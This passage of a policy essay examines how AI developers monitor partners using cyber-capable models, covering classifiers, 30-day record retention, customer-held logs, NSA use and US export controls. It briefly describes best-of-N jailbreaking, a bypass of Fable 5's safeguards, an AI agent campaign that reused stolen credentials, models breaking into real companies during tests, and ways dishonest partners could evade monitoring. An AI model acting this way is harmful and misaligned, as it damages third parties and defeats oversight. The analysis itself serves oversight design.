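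METR doesn't appear to have published its review of the break-ins during Irregular's tests as of early December. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended, so the review may not be finished. Until METR publishes it, the main public accounts come from the two companies whose misunderstanding allowed the break-ins.

METR has to be competent too. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. It also reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking third parties during its tests. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so it would be worth having another evaluator repeat METR's scan.

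## Monitoring what partners do with the models

Anthropic found the break-ins during Irregular's tests because it still had the transcripts, including one that was about seven months old. Reviewing what defenders do with the same models is harder. Many defenders don't want an AI company to keep copies of their prompts, which can reveal clients' secrets and unfixed flaws, and much of what they legitimately ask for looks like an attack.

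### Classifiers that flag but don't block

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, it monitored them with probe classifiers. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates what kind of task the model is doing. The system card, Anthropic's safety report for the model, sorts suspicious tasks into three categories. "Prohibited use" is work that is hardly ever innocent, such as writing computer worms. "High risk dual use", such as developing exploits, has some innocent purposes but could do serious harm. Plain "dual use", such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually innocent.

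Anthropic planned to block the first category and much of the second in models for general release. It blocked nothing for the Mythos partners, because the release was so limited and Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to be able to use the model. A flag therefore only marked activity that might deserve a closer look, and by then the partner could already have the exploit.

If a classifier flags a partner's work as building a worm, the developer has reason to call the partner, since few defenders ever need one. Exploit flags are harder to interpret. A penetration tester doing legitimate work might trigger the exploit classifier 50 times a day, and a tester who had strayed into the network of a supplier that never agreed to testing would trigger it in the same way.

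Anthropic now blocks some requests from approved defenders, but in its test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards did not stop any attacks by users with Red Team Access. After admitting penetration-testing firms, Anthropic still relies mostly on monitoring them.

### Why Anthropic requires 30 days of records

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days. These models include Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic lifts some safeguards for trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with the safeguards in place. Many businesses had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned them that the new rule overrode those agreements for any use of these models, with no way to opt out.

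Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Attackers can also spread a campaign across several agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that, in September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

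Suppose an intruder wants to break into a hospital's network. On Monday he asks the model to explain a mail server's error message. On Wednesday he asks for a script that tries a list of logins, and on Friday he asks how to move a large file without setting off an alarm. An authorised tester might make any of these requests, but the three together are more suspicious than any one alone.

Combining evidence from many requests can make an intruder much easier to detect. As a rough example, suppose 1 user in 1,000 is an intruder, and intruders make a certain kind of request 1.5 times as often as honest testers do. After one such request, the chance that the user is an intruder is only about 0.15%. If the requests are independent, 20 of them raise the odds by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and the chance to about 77%. Requests from the same job aren't independent, so the true gain would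 be smaller. A system that discards each request after checking it can't combine this evidence, so it starts from 1 in 1,000 every time.

Anthropic could get part of this benefit without storing any text. Even for customers with zero data retention, it keeps its classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy, and it could add those up over time. But the results only cover what the classifiers were looking for at the time. An analyst who later wants to know whether 20 requests all concerned the same hospital can find out only if someone kept the requests.

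It is less clear why 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues it needs to store data for a meaningful length of time, but doesn't claim that the analysis requires 30 days in particular. A month is long enough to connect the intruder's three requests but would have been far too short for the oldest break-in during Irregular's tests. Keeping records for a year would help investigators, though it would also create a much larger collection of other people's secrets.

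By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log that they can't edit or switch off records each time they do. Anthropic deletes most records after 30 days, but it may keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

### The case for confidentiality

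Customers had good reasons to object. Many work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and have staff trained and cleared to handle them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that letting another company store such material also meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts. Most of these firms already monitored their own employees and accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but they didn't want the reviewer to work for Anthropic.

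Security teams have another reason to object to Anthropic storing their prompts. A month of prompts could describe dozens of unfixed flaws, so a thief who copied Anthropic's records would get many teams' findings at once. Keeping each team's records in its own cloud account removes that single target, although some teams will guard their records less well than Anthropic would.

Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI announced that it expected to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires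 data logs* (2026). The customers' case was reasonable, but this kind of competition also rewards the developer that asks to see the least customer data.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and on 23 November it opened a public beta to eligible customers. Under EFS, the 30 days of prompts and outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer holds the encryption keys. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen logins, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

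When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a Safety Case, which lists the harm category, the case's status and the transcripts' ID numbers, but none of their text. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, the team should respond within seven days, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

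In September, Anthropic described the flags as going directly to the customer. By November it had explained that it also gets an alert, though it can't see the related data. Without that alert, a customer could ignore a flag and nobody outside the customer's company would know. Customers choose separately whether to own the storage, hold the keys and turn off human review by Anthropic, so a partner could keep its records in its own cloud and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged ones.

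EFS applies to Mythos models as well as Fable. In September, Anthropic offered some customers zero data retention until EFS was ready, but only for Fable 5 and 5.1. By early December, it had listed Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the models that eligible organisations could use under EFS, but it didn't specify there whether members of Glasswing or the Cyber Verification Program were eligible. FIS, a financial technology company that tests Anthropic's models on its own systems through Glasswing, expected to be. It said EFS would expand that work and send flags straight to its security team.

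### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI generally requires GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention to use a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Like EFS, it searches for patterns across related requests without letting the developer's staff read them. These customers keep the content on infrastructure they control. In another version of the system, OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert, and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

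OpenAI also reserves the right to move a particular customer to what it calls Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff can then read content that the classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to honest customers, but it also gives anyone misusing the model time to stop before OpenAI can read anything incriminating.

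Individual members of Daybreak Blue get much less privacy. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and that zero data retention never did. Individuals are also the only members whose Blue sessions OpenAI plans to train on unless they opt out. So OpenAI can probably see more of what a lone researcher does with the weaker tier than of what a company does with GPT-6 Cyber under zero data retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June rule likewise still applies to subscribers outside its enterprise plans.

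### A thief, a rogue employee and a dishonest firm

How well these arrangements work depends on who is misusing the model. This could be a thief who has bought a hospital's login, a tester who secretly attacks a former employer, or a testing firm whose directors tell staff to hack a client's competitor.

| | Anthropic holds the records | EFS, with Anthropic's human review off | Private Safety Processing |
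|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a flag | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the content | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Who can read the transcripts | Anthropic's approved reviewers, if flagged | The customer | The customer |
| Thief | Anthropic can suspend the account, but may not know what is normal for the hospital | The hospital can recognise the intruder and cancel the login | The hospital can cancel the login, or OpenAI can act on the signal |
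| Rogue employee | The reviewer is independent of the employee | Depends on who at the firm reviews the flag | Depends on who at the firm reviews the flag, unless OpenAI acts first |
| Dishonest directors | Anthropic's reviewers might notice | The directors control the review | The directors control the review, but OpenAI can act on the signal |

The thief is the easiest of the three for a customer to deal with. Someone using a stolen login makes requests that look ordinary one at a time, so the developer has to watch for changes over days or weeks. Once the developer flags a change, the hospital wants the thief out as much as the developer does, and it knows things the developer doesn't, such as when the login's owner is on holiday.

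Speed is the main difficulty. Under EFS, as Help Net Security points out, the customer has to staff the alert queue, and a hospital with two security employees may not look at it until Monday. A thief could do a lot of damage in the seven days allowed for a response. Anthropic could presumably suspend the login as soon as it got its own alert, but without the transcripts, it wouldn't know whether it was stopping a thief or the hospital's own team responding to an attack.

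Against a rogue employee, most of the arrangement's value depends on who reads the flag. In an ordinary bank department, that would be the security team, which has no stake in the case. But at most partners, the security team is the one using the cyber-capable model. A tester's case might go to the tester himself or to a friend. He could also be the investigator's boss, as Williams was at Trenchant. A partner can fix much of this by sending Safety Cases about the security team to its auditors or lawyers. A developer could make this a condition of access, since it places little burden on the partner.

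Anthropic's own reviewers are independent of the tester but know less about the job. If he told the model that his former employer was a client, they would have to ask the firm whether that was true. They would still be more likely to notice a false claim than if they saw only a category.

Dishonest directors are the hardest to catch. Under EFS, the software alerts them when it flags something, and they then report to Anthropic on their own conduct. They can call the flag a false alarm, and they control access to the transcripts that would show otherwise.

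The developer could still act on the alerts alone, but it would cut off many honest firms. Suppose 200 firms take part, two of them have dishonest directors, and in a given month a serious alert comes up at 80% of the dishonest firms and 10% of the honest ones. The developer would expect alerts at about 21 firms that month, fewer than two of them dishonest. It could suspend all 21, or ask each for an explanation and probably accept it. A dishonest firm that had an alert every month would eventually stand out, but so would an honest firm that did an unusual amount of exploit work.

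Reading the transcripts would help to tell these firms apart, so Anthropic could require partners to leave its human review on for the tiers that permit offensive work. The directors could still have their staff describe every target as a client. If client confidentiality prevents a partner from accepting Anthropic's review, the partner could use an outside reviewer who is cleared to see the material. The developer should choose that reviewer, because audits in Gujarat improved when plants no longer chose their auditors.

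None of this matters much for the banks that helped to design EFS. The directors of a large bank are very unlikely to order an attack on a stranger, and the bank would have a lot to lose if they did. The risk is greater with a small company that sells exploits. Anthropic's decision about which Mythos users are eligible for EFS therefore matters more to security than who holds the keys.

### What the records can't show

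According to Forrester, Anthropic says the safeguards on the public Fable 5 redirect requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes harmless requests as well as misuse, because the safeguards are deliberately cautious. It is also a poor guide to what approved defenders do, since Anthropic lifts many of these safeguards for them. To judge how well a developer monitors its partners, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the developer received, how many it dismissed as false alarms, and how many partners lost access as a result.

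Even complete transcripts leave out some of the most important facts. A user may say that a client agreed to a test, but the agreement itself is in a contract somewhere else. Transcripts also cover only one developer's models. A dishonest firm could have Mythos 5 look for flaws in a popular router, which is normal work for a defender, and then build the attack with an open-weight model on its own computers, where no AI developer would see it.

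The transcripts also end when the model delivers its answer, so they can't show whether the firm then reported the flaw or sold it. If the firm waited six weeks to sell the flaw, the transcripts would normally have been deleted under the 30-day rule by then.

A developer that can read the transcripts could record each serious flaw that a partner finds in someone else's product, and ask the product's maker three months later whether anyone had reported it. A partner might have a good explanation for one missing report, such as a maker that never answers its email, but a dozen would be harder to explain. Under EFS or Private Safety Processing, the developer wouldn't know which flaws to ask about unless the partner told it.

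## Governments as partners and as gatekeepers

When a monitoring system built for companies raises an alert, the developer relies on the customer being able to explain what happened. An intelligence agency often can't, because the law forbids it to discuss classified work with outsiders. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the clearest example, defends the government's most sensitive networks and also spies on foreign ones, partly by breaking into them. A developer that gives the NSA a cyber-capable model therefore has a partner whose job includes attacking systems without their owners' consent.

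### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which fell out with Anthropic early in 2026. During talks over a $200 million contract, the department demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a penalty that puts it in the same category as firms such as Huawei, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the label in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the blacklist stand in April.

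That month, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview. One of them said use was spreading within the department. Axios couldn't establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. The engineers reportedly guided the NSA's use of the model and adapted it to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA first tried the model on its own systems,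 then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses.

Much less is on the record. The Associated Press reported that an official has acknowledged Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, but that is defensive work. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the Financial Times report, and Anthropic didn't comment. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* repeat the same report, so they don't corroborate it. Two outlets have independently reported that the NSA has the model, so that part is quite likely. The claim of offensive use rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources, who left it unclear whether the NSA has attacked anyone with Mythos.

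If the report is right, the NSA doesn't share two of the norms that developers ask other partners to follow. It needs its own government's permission to attack a system, but not the owner's. When it finds a flaw, the US government decides case by case whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for its own use.

Suppose the NSA uses Mythos to find 40 flaws in a popular make of router. It tells the manufacturer about 30 and keeps 10 for spying. The manufacturer fixes the 30, and the agency looks like an excellent partner. But every hospital and bank that owns the router is still exposed to anyone else who finds the other 10.

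None of this necessarily breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon two uses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and foreign hacking is neither. Anthropic has said that Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 for defensive work, so the NSA may have separate terms. Anthropic's engineers helped the agency, so it seems unlikely that the NSA was secretly breaking its agreement.

There is a reasonable case for such terms, since the NSA operates under laws that elected politicians can change, and hostile states probably have AI hacking tools of their own. These reasons support letting a government hack, but they give the developer no evidence that the agency follows the norms the developer sets for everyone else. Anthropic could at least publish whether its terms allow offensive use. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner whose systems the NSA reportedly examined, has an interest in knowing.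 The reports don't cover whether the NSA told Microsoft what it found.

### OpenAI's ban on offensive work

In April, OpenAI promised to extend its cyber programme to governments "at every level", including for national security missions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. The terms it used for governments in August allow only lawful, authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. They forbid offensive operations, unauthorised access, phishing, data theft, sabotage, and deploying or improving malware. Contractors can use the access only for the approved government work.

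The explicit ban on offensive operations matters because "authorised" is ambiguous for a spy agency. If the terms required only authorisation, the NSA could argue that the president had authorised an attack on an Iranian server.

Enforcing the ban is harder. OpenAI's general terms require customers to report their own misuse immediately. For an intelligence agency, this could mean telling a private company about a secret operation, and that disclosure might be a crime. The terms also require customers to cover OpenAI's losses from misuse, but exempt government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI could still end the agency's access, but only if it found out about the breach.

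In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form in use by November, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. OpenAI can therefore identify these customers from the start and monitor some of them normally. For example, a city water department using the model on OpenAI's servers is no harder to monitor than a bank. Monitoring becomes difficult when an agency runs the model on a classified network and keeps the logs there.

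When a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI's system sends the company only the category and severity of each alert. On classified work, this information would reveal little about compliance, because an NSA team testing its own network would set off the same exploit alerts as a team preparing to attack someone else's. The number of alerts could also expose operations. If a unit that normally triggers 20 alerts a week suddenly triggers 300, anyone who sees the numbers can guess that something is about to happen.

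Staff with security clearances could see more. An engineer who works beside the agency's hackers, as Anthropic's reportedly do, would probably know whether they were attacking anybody. But the engineer couldn't lawfully tell a manager who lacks the clearance, and the agency could send the engineer home. The engineer's job is also to make the project succeed, which makes it harder to report that the customer is breaking the contract.

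A developer could limit the model, for example by letting the agency use it only to scan code. That would make it harder for the agency to carry out a whole attack with the model. But the agency could still scan the router software on its own network and use any flaws it found against other people's routers.

The most promising check is probably a review by an inspector whom both sides accept and who already has the right clearance. The inspector could read the logs, compare them with the contract and tell OpenAI only whether the agency had complied. An agency's inspector general could do this without revealing secrets to the company. But inspectors general work for the government and normally check whether an agency has obeyed the law, so the agency would have to agree to let one also check its compliance with a company's terms. OpenAI's published terms don't include such an arrangement.

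A developer that discovered a breach might still hesitate to cut off the agency, because the government also has power over the developer and used that power in June.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners got them. Developers could also work with the government to choose those partners. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to fall under the framework. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

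A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported this from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

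Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including partners it had already vetted, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that approves organisations may know a hospital group well without knowing the nationality of each of its engineers. Microsoft's country limits on its early-warning programme were simpler to apply because they depend on which laws a firm is subject to rather than its employees' nationality.

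The letter gave no specific security reason but relied on two provisions of export-control law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to tell a single company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips to China.

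Applying the law to an AI model was new. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers to prompts but never the model itself. Mayer Brown points to official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It also cites a bill in Congress that would give Commerce a power the department seemed to assume it already had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a chatbot's answers with compiled software, which the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It's hard to see why the possibility of copying a model from its answers should be treated differently.

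Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. The provision on military intelligence fits a fear that Chinese spies might use Mythos much better than it fits a ban on all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### The evidence for the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a strong stake in this result. But Katie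 Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

On 14 June, a group of security leaders sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director an open letter asking them to lift the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it, and nearly 150 people signed. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* accepted that AI was making it much easier to find and exploit flaws. The signatories wanted the government to assess such risks through "an open, scientific and transparent process". They noted that Fable 5's guardrails were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Stamos argued that defenders were racing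 to fix bugs while China stockpiled them, and that it was foolish to take away the defenders' best tools.

The signatories wanted the models back, but their argument that other models could do the same work is still strong because anyone can test it. The government published no evidence in reply.

The government only partly explained its order. Officials complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Press reports also said that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, denied to a House committee that the order was based on a phone call. He said the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).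 He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and said no such review was required.

Kessler attributed the government's technical assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the government had classified evidence that it hasn't described, or it acted without much support from its own experts.

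The government had good reason not to take Anthropic's word that its safeguards worked, but the Amazon report was a poor reason to cut off the Mythos partners. Those partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them almost nothing new. An order against them would make sense if officials thought that some partners would leak their access or pass it to China. Axios reported that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, but the government didn't publicly accuse any partner.

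On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Commerce to ask what criteria it had used, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### How the government chose partners

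On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and kept the right to change the list at any time. In two weeks the government had gone from deciding access by nationality to trusting named organisations and everyone they employed. The developers' programmes work the same way and carry the same risk from insiders.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, at first to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who they were, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described them as "government-approved". OpenAI was still responsible for vetting the partners if it only shared their names, whereas if the government approved them, a customer or a victim could fairly ask officials what they had checked.

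Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of Glasswing's members, at home and abroad. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report any malicious activity to the US government, according to DW, citing Reuters. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises. The promise to report malicious activity presumably covers a partner's misuse, but only if Anthropic discovers it.

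Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's trusted-partner programme as highly sought after in corporate America and surrounded by confusion. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. That description seems fair, given that Kessler told the House committee companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

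Secrecy makes the government's list even harder to judge than Anthropic's early choices for Glasswing. A water company that the government rejects can't tell which condition it failed. Officials may know things that a developer can't, such as whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at the company. This helps them vet partners, and they could keep such information secret while publishing the ordinary criteria.

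The NSA's position is awkward too. Its director decides which models the framework covers, and the agency has a leading role in testing them. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An agency that breaks into foreign networks could therefore have a powerful model for up to a month before the defenders of those networks. The executive order allows limits on how the government uses a model during this period, so a developer could ask for a promise that the NSA will only test it. But checking that promise would be as hard as checking OpenAI's ban on offensive work.

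The order also created a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The Treasury leads it but had to consult the NSA when setting it up. Foreign partners might worry that flaws they report there will reach American hackers before a fix is ready. But the clearinghouse is voluntary, so a partner that doesn't trust it can stay out.

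Government control has also reduced outside checks on the models. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended this as standing policy, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving access to AISI or any other organisation outside the United States. AISI had found serious problems with Mythos 5's behaviour only weeks before. American authorities can do some of AISI's testing instead, but they include an agency that wants the model for its own use.

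### Which laws apply to a partner

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to a testing firm that breaks into a company without permission, whether or not it uses an AI model. The executive order told the Attorney General to prioritize such cases when they involve AI. The Act would seldom apply to the developer, because it generally requires intent to gain access without permission. For the same reason, it fits deliberate misuse much better than an evaluator's mistake.

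The Act wouldn't normally apply to a firm that finds a flaw in its own copy of some software and sells it. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets because the exploits he sold belonged to his employer, but a firm that discovers a flaw itself has stolen nothing. Sanctions law forbids a sale to Williams's Russian buyer, and export controls may require a licence to send an exploit abroad. A sale to an American broker who isn't under sanctions may break no law, which would leave the developer with only its contract.

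The hacking law also exempts the lawfully authorised work of US intelligence agencies, so the same break-in could be a crime for a penetration tester but legal for the NSA.

Newer AI laws mostly regulate developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for the duties in California and New York, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois audits, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) for the proposals before Congress.

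| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |
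| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | A federal regulator could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

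No duty in the table requires developers to vet partners, publish the criteria for choosing them or report their misuse of a model. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring published criteria. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish the model's intended uses and any general conditions on its use. Anthropic could comply by stating that Mythos is for approved defenders, without explaining how it approves them.

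SB 53's duty to report incidents would miss most misuse by partners. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If a tester directed a model to rob a hospital of $5 million, the attack would meet neither condition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so lawful hacking by the NSA wouldn't count however much damage it did.

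The other measures could affect partners indirectly. If a developer's published safety framework described how it vets partners, an auditor in Illinois might check whether the developer had followed that process. A federal regulator with the power to block a release could withhold approval until the developer had shown how it would choose and monitor its partners.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would matter most for accidents. It might well have made Anthropic liable for the break-ins during Irregular's tests, since nobody intended the models to attack real companies. It would do much less about a partner that deliberately used a model to attack someone, because the model would then be doing what its user intended.
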